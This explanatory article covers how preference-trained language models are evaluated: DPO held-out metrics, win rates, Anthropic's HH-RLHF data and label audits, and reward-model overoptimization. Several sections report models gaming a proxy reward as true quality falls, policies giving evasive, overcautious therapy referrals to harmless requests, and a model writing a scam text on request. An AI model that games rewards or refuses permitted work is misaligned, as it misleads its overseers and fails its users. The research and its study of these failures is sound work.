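# Evaluating a preference-trained model with held-out preference data and with generated responses

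## What the two kinds of evaluation measure

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one) and writes a response by drawing one token after another. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a model that can continue almost any passage but often answers questions badly, so developers train it further. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Then they use preference training, in which it learns from judgements by people or other language models that one answer is better than another. Developers usually want to make the model more helpful to its users and less likely to do harm.

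Developers can check whether preference training has worked in two ways. They can keep some of the judged pairs of answers out of training and test whether a model picks the better answer in each, or they can have the trained model write its own answers and examine those. Whether a good result on one implies a good result on the other depends on how each is calculated. Readers can easily assume that it does, because papers and training logs report both under similar names, sometimes in one table. Following a single pair is the easiest way to see what goes into each result.

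### A pair, from annotation to the held-out split

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) asked two versions of a chat model how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The first answered zero and explained that metal and plastic are not food. The second replied that nobody can digest an "adult-sized helicopter" and warned of hazardous materials inside. If an annotator marks the first reply as better, the prompt and the two replies form a preference pair. The first reply is the chosen response, written $y_w$ in the formulas below (w for winner), and the second is the rejected response, $y_l$.

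*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the classic form of annotation, in which developers sample two responses from the supervised model and human labellers pick between them. Tunstall and colleagues took their training pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four responses written by various models and rated by GPT-4. They used the response with the highest mean rating as the chosen one and drew the rejected one at random from the other three. Both responses in such a pair can be good, or both can be bad, because the pair records only which one was preferred and not how good either one is.

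Even the order of the two responses in a preference pair is uncertain. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that most preference datasets rely on a single rater or publish only the aggregate choice, so users of the data cannot tell a unanimous choice from a near tie.

Before training, the developer sets some pairs aside. *AgenticGen* (2026), which describes a system that plans and drafts video ads for TikTok, used 50,000 pairs for each of its two stages and held out 10% of them, or 5,000 per stage, for validation. If the helicopter pair is held out, no training step uses it, and developers use it only for scoring.

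### The route through a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model $r$, which gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a numerical score. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links scores to preferences. It makes the probability that a rater prefers one response depend only on the difference between the two scores:

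$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 0.85 gives 70%. Training adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as it can make them, which amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over the training pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

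Reward-model accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher. Its practical maximum is below 100% because raters disagree. If the true difference in reward were 0.85 on every pair, 30% of individual raters would pick the other response, and even a perfect reward model would agree with only 70% of their labels. Accuracy also depends on how many responses the model has to choose from. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models cope with diverse preferences, one of the stronger models (Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B) reached 70% on pairs but 49% when it had to find the right response among several. The second task is harder, and guessing also gives a lower score on it.

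Only now does the policy, the language model that people will use, come into it. It writes responses to training prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy $\pi$ so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the supervised model from which training starts. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses is from the reference model's, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this difference. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

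A developer can measure a reward model's accuracy before training any policy against it. If the developer then trained ten policies against that reward model, some good and some bad, the accuracy would be the same for all ten.

### The route through DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model by a change of variables. The objective above has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best policy is

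$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In words, the best policy takes the reference probability of each response, scales it up or down according to the reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which makes it hopelessly expensive to estimate. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

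$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z$ term cancels. Putting the policy under training in the place of $\pi^*$ turns the Bradley-Terry loss into the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

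The implicit reward of a response is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It is positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if training has made it less probable. It does not measure how probable the response is in absolute terms.

### Reading the held-out numbers

That last property causes most of the confusion over held-out metrics, and the helicopter pair shows how. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen reply a probability of 0.02 and the rejected reply 0.20, and DPO training changes these to 0.04 and 0.15. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Tunstall and colleagues used, the pair contributes the following.

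| Metric | What enters into it | The helicopter pair |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model accuracy | The scores of a separate reward model | No value: DPO has no such model |
| Implicit-reward accuracy | For each response, policy probability divided by reference probability | 2 against 0.75: correct |
| Margin | Reward of the chosen response minus reward of the rejected one | 0.098 |
| Validation loss | $-\log\sigma$(margin), averaged over held-out pairs | 0.645, down from 0.693 |
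| Ranking accuracy | The policy's own probabilities for the two responses | 0.04 against 0.15: wrong |

Training doubled the probability of the chosen response and reduced that of the rejected response by a quarter, so the pair counts as correct for implicit-reward accuracy. Yet the model is still almost four times as likely to write the rejected response. Training multiplied the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected response's by 2.7, but it would have needed to multiply it by more than ten to make the chosen response more likely.

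Such pairs are common. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) compared the two orderings in a model they had trained with DPO, and found that it gave the chosen response the higher likelihood in only about half of its training pairs. They used the average log-probability per token because total probability falls as a response gets longer. The choice made a large difference when Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of a DPO-trained Zephyr model on one set of pairs, which was 42% with total probabilities and 54% with length-normalised ones. They consider ranking accuracy more relevant in practice than implicit-reward accuracy because users receive samples from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference model. They also warn that there is no clear way to sample from length-normalised probabilities, which makes the normalised figure hard to interpret.

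Training libraries do little to distinguish the terms. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the DPO documentation for the open-source training library TRL, defines "rewards/accuracies" as implicit-reward accuracy. Its logged metrics include the average log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses but not ranking accuracy. Thinking Machines, which makes the training library Tinker, calls implicit-reward accuracy simply "accuracy". In the sample log in its guide, the margin is one tenth of the difference between the two rewards, apparently because $\beta$ was applied twice. Margins from different libraries may therefore be on different scales, so it helps to check before comparing them.

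*AgenticGen* reports both accuracies in one table, with averages over the two stages of 50.2% for the supervised model and 57.4% for the DPO-trained model. The supervised model is the reference model, so its implicit rewards are all zero and cannot rank the responses. The paper therefore scores the supervised model by the likelihood of the two responses, which is ranking accuracy, and the DPO model by implicit reward. With 5,000 held-out pairs per stage, chance does not explain 57.4%, so DPO evidently learned something about which plans and drafts did better with viewers. But the seven-point difference is between two different metrics, and it does not establish that the trained model has become more likely to write the better draft.

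Validation loss, margin and accuracy can also part company within a single run. Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta*, the page for the Zephyr model released in 2023, includes the full log of its DPO training:

| Held-out metric | Step 400 | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.496 | 0.750 |
| Implicit-reward accuracy | 80% | 78% |
| Margin | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Log-probability of chosen response | −254 | −299 |
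| Log-probability of rejected response | −272 | −340 |

An untrained policy has a loss of 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, because every margin is zero. The finished model has a higher loss than this, while its accuracy is almost unchanged and its margin has more than doubled. These figures are consistent because the loss penalizes confident mistakes. If a model orders 78% of pairs correctly with a margin of 1 and the rest wrongly with a margin of −1, its loss is 0.53. If the margins grow to 3 and −3, with the same pairs right and wrong, the loss rises to 0.71.

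The log-probabilities in the last two rows show that both responses in the average pair became less probable. The rejected response's fell faster, so the margin grew even though the chosen response also became less likely. The probability they lost went to responses outside the pairs. A log-probability of −254 is about one chance in $10^{110}$, so the probabilities in the helicopter example are unrealistically large. A held-out pair covers two of an enormous number of possible answers, and the model will almost certainly write neither of them.

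### Measurements on generated responses

Measurements on generated responses begin by sampling from the model. The difference shows when the two kinds of quantity stand next to each other. For a set $D$ of held-out pairs and any scoring function $s$, held-out accuracy is

$$A = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{s(x,y_w) > s(x,y_l)\}\Big]$$

and the win rate against a baseline model, with a judge $J$ that returns 1 when it prefers the policy's response, is

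$$W = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi,\; y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\Big[J(x,y,y')\Big]$$

In $W$ the policy determines which responses are judged, whereas in $A$ the responses are fixed and the policy can appear only inside the scoring function. Responses sampled from the model under evaluation are on-policy, and all others are off-policy. If developers drew their pairs from the supervised model, the pairs are on-policy at the first step and become increasingly off-policy as training changes the model. The UltraFeedback pairs were off-policy for Zephyr from the beginning because other models wrote them. Chen and colleagues point out that a strong classifier of preferences could reach a high ranking accuracy and still write poor text.

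Win rate is the most common measurement on generated responses, and it means little unless the baseline is named. Zephyr won 90.6% of comparisons against OpenAI's older model text-davinci-003 on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts. Meng and colleagues later followed the Zephyr recipe with the same base model and datasets, and their DPO model won 12.5% on AlpacaEval 2, where the opponent is GPT-4 Turbo. When ties are allowed, a model can win less than half of its comparisons and still win more often than its opponent. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini scored each response from 1 to 10, and equal scores counted as a tie. One set of DPO-trained models won 49.4% of comparisons with their supervised versions, which won 45.5%.

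A reward model can score generated responses in place of the judge. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) samples eight responses to each prompt and records the highest reward, which measures the best of eight attempts, not the typical one. It also compares the models on downstream tasks, because reward can keep rising while general ability falls (overoptimization). The reward model used for evaluation should differ from the one used in training, but *AgenticGen* used the same two for both. After DPO, it trained further policies by reinforcement learning, using a reward model of advertising performance, a reward model of human quality standards, or both. It then used those reward models to compare the policies' videos with the supervised model's. The policy trained on performance alone won 61% on performance and 52% on quality, and the policy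 trained on quality alone won 51% and 60%. Each policy would be expected to do best on the measure it was trained on, whether or not the videos improved. The paper's better evidence is a live test, in which the fully trained system's click-through rate was 2.7% higher, in relative terms, than the supervised version's.

A task check can score some responses without relying on opinion. It compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, runs generated code against tests, or verifies that an output has the required format. A model can have a high win rate and still do poorly on a task check. The Zephyr page that gives the win rate of 90.6% also gives a score of 12.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Generated responses can also reveal more basic faults. When Tunstall and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied DPO directly to the base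 model, the model answered a question correctly and then repeatedly printed the markers that open the system's, the user's and the assistant's turns. Scoring held-out pairs would not have exposed this fault, because those responses end where their writers stopped.

The basic measurements of harmlessness are the harmful-response rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model goes along with, and the refusal rate. Both are needed because a model that refuses everything has a harmful-response rate of zero. Over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests, needs a separate prompt set because a refusal there counts as a failure rather than a success. The other metrics provide little information about harmlessness, as the example of Zephyr shows. Tunstall and colleagues list instruction-following, honesty and helpfulness as the criteria for GPT-4's ratings, and their main benchmarks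 also concern helpfulness. When they asked the model for a scam text message, it wrote one and added a disclaimer that the text was for educational purposes. The developers had filtered the training data to remove what they call its in-built alignment, which raised the benchmark score. They warn on their own page that the model is likely to produce problematic text on request.

### Precision and cost

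Held-out accuracy is a more precise measurement than a win rate. For a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ independent cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly $\pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. An accuracy of 70% on 5,000 pairs has a margin of about 1.3 percentage points. A win rate of 50% on 500 prompts, the size of the benchmark Arena-Hard, has a margin of about 4.4 points, and matching the precision of the accuracy figure would take about 6,000 prompts. The margin of error that papers report for a win rate is often a single standard error, as with Zephyr's 1.03 points, and must be doubled to give the approximate 95% margin. These margins don't account for the judge's errors, such as a bias toward long answers.

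Evaluating a model on held-out preference data takes much less work than measuring its win rate. Scoring a supplied response takes one pass through the policy and one through the reference model, and the reference values need computing only once. A win rate requires the model to generate every response token by token and a judge to read them all. For *AgenticGen*, each generated draft also had to be made into a finished video before it could be scored.

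The advantage depends on having enough pairs, and a log does not always make clear how many were used. Every accuracy in the Zephyr log is a whole multiple of 1/64, which suggests that the trainer computed each one on only 64 pairs. If so, the interval is about ten points either way, and the movements between 70% and 88% over the run are largely noise. More pairs would reduce this noise, but the accuracy would still estimate $A$ rather than the win rate.

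### What held-out pairs are good for

Held-out metrics are useful for checking the training process. At the first step of DPO, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the loss should be 0.693 and every margin should be zero. Any other value suggests a setup fault, such as the wrong reference checkpoint or a difference in how the two models receive the text. If accuracy falls well below 50% during training, this suggests that the chosen and rejected responses were swapped during data processing. If accuracy stays near 50% and the loss near 0.693, the model is not learning the preferences, because the learning rate is too low or the labels are inconsistent. In Tinker's sample log, the loss is 0.684 and the margin is close to zero 8% of the way through a run. These values are normal that early but would be a bad sign at the end.

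Comparing training loss with held-out loss also reveals overfitting to the pairs. Zephyr's training loss fell from 0.50 to 0.09 as the second pass through the data began, because the model had started to memorise pairs from the first pass. The loss on held-out pairs showed no comparable drop. Chen and colleagues mark the start of overfitting at the lowest validation loss, which in Zephyr's log occurs at step 400 of about 5,800.

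Stopping there would have skipped most of the training that produced the released model. Tunstall and colleagues compared models after one and three passes of DPO. The score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, rose from 7.00 to 7.34, and the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 86.1% to 90.6%, a gain of nearly three standard errors. They were surprised that such strong overfitting did no harm on either benchmark. The validation loss correctly showed that the model was becoming overconfident about other models' responses, but the model's own responses improved over the same steps.

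## Anthropic's 2022 assistant: preference-model accuracy and human comparisons

GPT-4 supplied both the ratings that Zephyr learned from and the grades it received on MT-Bench. In an earlier project at the AI company Anthropic, people did both jobs. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues trained reward models, which they call preference models, on human choices and measured their accuracy on held-out pairs. They then trained policies against these models and paid people to compare the policies in conversation. The models are long out of date, but researchers still train and test on the data, known as HH-RLHF. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) calls it a standard benchmark for alignment research.

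### Collecting the pairs

Bai and colleagues hired crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to chat with language models of 52 billion parameters. At each turn, a worker saw two responses and picked one to continue with. A typical conversation produced about four such pairs. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for advice or for help with some piece of text and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the red-teaming task, they tried to make a model misbehave and picked the more *harmful* response, so the "chosen" response in a harmlessness pair is the one the worker passed over.

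The researchers largely let the workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful, and did not select workers by how much their choices agreed with anyone else's. About 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the early data. The researchers judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, hoping that good writers would also be good judges. Workers could state how strong each preference was, and the researchers dropped the pairs with the weakest preferences. The remaining pairs are probably easier to rank than a random sample of pairs of the models' responses.

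The data came in three stages, as better models became available to write the responses:

| Stage | Source of the responses | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | Accuracy of the final reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Best-of-N | The highest-scoring response, usually of 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Online | Policies trained with RLHF, replaced about weekly | 22,000 | none | 67% |

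### Accuracy on the held-out pairs

The last column gives the accuracy of a single reward model, trained on all three stages, so the fall from 74% to 67% comes from differences in the pairs. Bai and colleagues attribute the fall to better responses, since two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. Accuracy also fell when they kept only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and it kept falling as they raised the threshold.

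The harder pairs still improved the policy. In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained one policy on about 44,000 base pairs and another on the same number of pairs drawn equally from the three stages. Both were trained only for helpfulness, with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Ranking the three datasets by held-out accuracy would have put the base dataset first, even though training on it alone produced the worse policy.

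Adding data or parameters raised accuracy slowly. For the helpfulness pairs, Bai and colleagues fitted a curve that gives 72% accuracy for a reward model with 100 billion parameters trained on 80,000 pairs. If their formula uses the natural logarithm, ten times as many pairs would add about 3.5 percentage points.

A single average can also hide a serious failure. Reward models trained only on helpfulness pairs or only on harmlessness pairs did far worse than chance on the other kind. For example, a reward model that has learned to favour detailed assistance will favour it even when the request is for help planning a bank robbery. Training on both kinds largely solved the problem, especially for large models. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times its usual weight in the loss, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 points for the smallest model and 1.5 points for the largest.

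### What an accuracy of 70% can mean

Suppose that every pair has a truly better response, that a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, and that the reward model picks the truly better response with probability $q$. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the expected accuracy is

$$A = q(1-\varepsilon) + (1-q)\,\varepsilon$$

because the model gets credit when it and the label are both right and also when both are wrong. An accuracy of 70% then fits a weak model with perfect labels ($q = 0.70$, $\varepsilon = 0$) as well as a perfect model with 30% of the labels wrong. It also fits a model that is right 79% of the time when 15% of the labels are wrong. Held-out accuracy alone cannot separate these cases, and developers need some outside information about the labels.

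Bai and colleagues labelled about 320 held-out pairs themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63%, which they call poor in comparison with similar projects. A reward model can still reach 70% accuracy on the crowdworkers' labels despite this low agreement. If researchers and crowdworkers each pick the truly better response 75.5% of the time and err independently, they will agree on 63% of pairs, but a model that always picks the better response will match the crowdworkers on 75.5%. On those assumptions, the reward model's 74% accuracy on the base pairs is close to the ceiling of about 76%.

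The assumptions are doubtful, though. If crowdworkers share a taste that the researchers lack, a reward model can learn that taste and exceed the ceiling without being any better at finding good responses. The sample was also small, with a 95% margin of about five points. The authors suspect it was unusually difficult, because the reward model scored several points lower on it than on the full test set. Still, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, as one would expect if training had averaged out some individual workers' mistakes.

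Results on a second set of labels support the same conclusion. On comparisons that Anthropic had written earlier to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model scored 86%, while another research team had reported a mean human score of 75%. These pairs deliberately contrast good and bad behaviour, so they are probably easier than pairs from real conversations, and cleaner labels cannot account for all of the higher score. In the three pairs on which the reward model was most confidently wrong, it scored a polished but misleading answer higher than an honest admission of ignorance. One of the polished answers gave the number of US presidential electors as 270 and the number a candidate needs to win as 250. The correct numbers are 538 and 270.

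### Comparing the policies in conversation

To compare two policies, the researchers had a crowdworker chat with both at once. Each policy wrote one response at every turn, and the worker's pick counted as a win. They discarded comparisons in which the worker was unsure. They then converted the wins into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, in which a lead of $\Delta$ points corresponds to a win rate of

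$$W = \frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

A model that leads another by 100 Elo points is expected to win 64% of comparisons between them. Elo ratings use the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, with one unit of reward equal to about 174 Elo points. The researchers could therefore convert the reward model's scores into predicted Elo ratings and check them against the crowdworkers' choices.

Crowdworkers found that the policies improved during training, but by much less than the rise in reward predicted. Part of the gap came from the prompts. During training, a policy added one response to a conversation written by other models, whereas in the crowdworkers' tests the compared policies wrote every reply. When Bai and colleagues applied the reward model to the test conversations, its predictions came considerably closer to the human ratings. They attribute the rest of the gap to the reward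 model's failures on the policy's responses and to the difficulty of placing all models on a single scale.

The human comparisons also showed a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Workers preferred the policies trained only for helpfulness when judging helpfulness alone, but those policies were far easier to red-team. Policies trained for both aims were much less harmful. The researchers used the final policy's average log-probability per token to rank held-out pairs. The policy ranked them less accurately than the reward model did, and its accuracy on harmlessness pairs did not seem to improve during training. The researchers suspect that this was because most of the training prompts concerned helpfulness.

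Human win rates also depend on the prompts. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose exemplary conversations, and crowdworkers compared the writers' responses with those of two policies. They preferred the policy trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness to the writers in 56% of comparisons, and the helpfulness-only policy in 51%. The other Elo ratings instead ranked the helpfulness-only policy as more helpful. The researchers attributed the discrepancy to the writers' prompts, many of which they considered too easy to show where people would do better.

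### One reward model to train against and another to check

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues also used a cheaper check. They divided the pairs from the first two stages in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy against the first reward model and scored its responses with both. The second reward model played no part in training the policy, so a rise in only the first model's scores suggests that training has fitted the policy to quirks of that model.

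The two reward models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first reward model gave the policy a higher mean score than the second did, an early sign of overoptimization. The first reward model's held-out accuracy could not have shown this because it does not depend on the policy. Policies trained against small reward models also eventually scored poorly under a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

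The point at which the scores diverged is specific to this experiment, which limited responses to 32 tokens. Agreement between the two reward models is also weak evidence that a policy is sound. Both learned from the same crowdworkers' preferences and started from similar language models, so they can share a fault, and a policy that exploits it will score well on both. Bai and colleagues consider the experiment inconclusive for this reason.

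### Evasive replies that win the comparison

Earlier in the project, many policies responded to anything remotely sensitive in the same exaggerated way, advising users to seek therapy or professional help whenever they expressed any displeasure. The harmlessness labels had encouraged this even though they were correct. If one response helps with a burglary and the other says "I can't answer that", the second is less harmful, and a reward model that scores it higher matches the label. Learning to refuse in this way requires little more than recognising a harmful request.

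A better response to a harmful request would explain why it is harmful and perhaps try to talk the user out of it. The researchers call a model that can do this a "hostage negotiator". Their data contained few examples of this behavior, because workers always continued the conversation with the more harmful response. A model could learn what to avoid from the pairs after the first turn, but almost nothing about what a good answer would be.

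The researchers saw the imbalance in the reward scores only when they separated the scores by type of prompt. On red-teaming prompts, the policy's scores reached the upper extreme of those in the harmlessness data, while on helpfulness prompts they stayed within the ordinary range. The researchers concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and they partly corrected this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They also advised others to have red-teamers pick the best response instead of the worst, although in early trials some workers found it confusing to provoke harm while rewarding harmlessness. In its follow-up, *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness but switched to AI feedback for harmlessness.

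### Later audits of the labels

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) places HH-RLHF in the first generation of general preference datasets. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) carried out the most extensive recent audit of HH-RLHF's labels in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*. They measured the probability a language model assigned to the human choice in each of the 160,800 training pairs, first with the pair alone and then after showing the model each of 15 similar labelled pairs, one at a time. They used the changes in probability to flag the 5% of pairs that seemed least consistent with similar pairs. They then had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each flagged pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most and judge whether either label was wrong.

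It found a wrong label in 41% of these comparisons. It also judged 14.9% of the labels to be wrong in a random sample of 1,490 pairs, which is more useful for estimating the ceiling. At that error rate, a perfect reward model would score about 85%, and one that scored 70% would be picking the better response 79% of the time. The real ceiling is probably lower, because Gemini was instructed to ignore pairs in which the choice was a toss-up.

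The test pairs contain similar errors. In one pair, a user says they have had a few drinks and asks whether they can drive. The response marked as better suggests they try driving first to find out, while the other recommends taking the bus or calling an Uber. A reward model that scores the bus or Uber response higher gets this pair wrong, which lowers its measured accuracy.

Song and colleagues used Gemini to confirm 191 errors of this kind among the test pairs. When they added models from Meta and Anthropic as judges, at least two of the three judges agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on 38. The judges differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a label wrong, so the 14.9% is a rough estimate from one judge.

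Training results also suggest that the labels themselves limit the score. In 2026, Song and colleagues used DPO to train Qwen3.5-9B, a much newer model than Anthropic's, and it reached an implicit-reward accuracy of 68.5% on the full test set. Correcting or removing the flagged training labels raised this to 69.0% in a single run. These figures are not strictly comparable with Anthropic's, which came from separate reward models and a different split of the data. But four years of progress in language models brought no visible gain, which is hard to explain otherwise.

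Other audits examined the responses themselves rather than their ranking. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 chosen responses from the harmlessness data. They considered 11.8% acceptable because the model refused for safety reasons or explained the harm. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed to answer properly, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and had been chosen because the alternative was worse. A reward model can therefore achieve perfect accuracy on these pairs even though most of the chosen responses are ones no developer would want.

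*Elephant in the Room* (2024) found a similar contrast between the two halves of the data when cleaning them. It removed 1,023 of 2,307 harmlessness pairs from the base stage but only 96 of 2,341 helpfulness pairs. The removed pairs had toxic content, empty responses, two identical responses, or a choice too close to call. A reward model can order identical responses correctly only by luck.

Across the whole dataset, *SEAL* (2024) counts 78% of chosen and 70% of rejected responses as helpful, and 94% and 90% as harmless. Refusals make up 4.8% of each group, so the labels do not favour refusing overall. This is compatible with the evasiveness Anthropic observed, because a refusal would tend to win a harmlessness comparison and lose a helpfulness one.

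### The same people as teachers and examiners

Crowdworkers supplied the training labels, the held-out labels and the final comparisons. Bai and colleagues also added the comparisons between policies to their training data, so some of the same data served for both training and evaluation. A consistent mistake by the workers can therefore go undetected at every stage of the evaluation.

In an example from the paper, crowdworkers did little fact-checking and often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work. A reward model trained on those choices would learn to reward such addresses, and its held-out accuracy would improve because the held-out labels contain the same preference. A policy trained against that model would include more of them, and crowdworkers would prefer its responses. Accuracy, reward and Elo rating would all rise as the answers became less truthful, but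 a program that tried to open the links would detect the fault immediately. Bai and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that training stops penalizing a model's errors once they are too subtle for annotators to notice.

Anthropic also used some checks that did not depend on the crowdworkers' opinions. One was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people and models often answer with common misconceptions. Training improved the large models' scores on it, which suggests that the workers' preferences had not made the models less truthful overall. However, Anthropic used the multiple-choice version, which does not test responses that the models write themselves.

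Using language models as auditors introduces another shared source of error. Song and colleagues found that three recent models rejected the human label on 73% to 83% of the test errors that Gemini had confirmed. They caution that the models may agree partly because language models share assumptions, and they collected no new human labels to check this agreement.

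## Ten reward models with known label errors: accuracy and the resulting policy

When people supply the labels, researchers can only estimate how many are wrong, and they cannot afford to have people judge every version of a policy. A simulation avoids both problems. A "gold" reward model takes the place of human preference, so the better of two responses is by definition the one it scores higher. Researchers use the gold model to label pairs of responses, train a second reward model (the proxy) on those labels, and optimize a policy against the proxy. They can then compute the policy's true quality, which is the average gold score of its responses.

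### A gold reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the method at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models on human feedback, while their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the response with the higher score as chosen, and the researchers held out 10% of the pairs for validation.

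They optimized a policy against each proxy in two ways. The first was best-of-N sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, and the user receives the one the proxy scores highest. The second was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples responses, makes those that score better than expected more probable, and limits how far each update can move the policy.

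With both methods, the gold score typically rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten samples, a small proxy picked "A sponge". From 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. From 30,000 samples, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold reward model scored at 0.55, slightly above the sponge. The gold reward model is evidently fallible too, but the simulation treats its scores as the truth. Scores for a single prompt vary erratically like this, and only averages over many prompts give smooth curves.

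### How far optimization has moved the policy

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the one it started from. For best-of-N, this divergence follows from N alone. Suppose that the proxy never gives two responses the same score, and let $u$ be the share of the policy's responses that score below a given one. For a single sample, $u$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For the best of N samples it has the density $Nu^{N-1}$, so

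$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For N = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8. It grows slowly, to 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10.0 for 60,000. The formula does not depend on the proxy, so a good reward model and a useless one move the distribution of responses equally far, and only the gold score shows whether the responses improved.

Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves fitted the average gold score, measured from the starting policy's score:

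$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ determines the early gain and $\beta$ the later decline, and each method has its own values. The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, the gold score would peak at a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 samples, and further sampling would make the chosen responses worse.

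The researchers chose the best-of-N curve from results for up to 1,000 samples. It also fitted later results for up to 60,000, which they had not seen when they chose it. Larger proxies and more training pairs reduced overoptimization. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning curve also describes DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 win rates in place of gold scores.

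### A high validation loss without overoptimization

If a held-out metric predicted how much optimization a reward model can withstand, developers would have little need for gold scores. Gao and colleagues hypothesised that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on, but found only weak evidence for this.

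Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reported a case against the hypothesis in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They had reproduced the OpenAI results with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences as the gold model. They trained five 44-million-parameter proxies on identical data with no label errors, changing only the random seed, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training data. The proxies' validation losses differed slightly. Under best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples, the proxy with the highest loss showed no overoptimization, while others with lower losses did.

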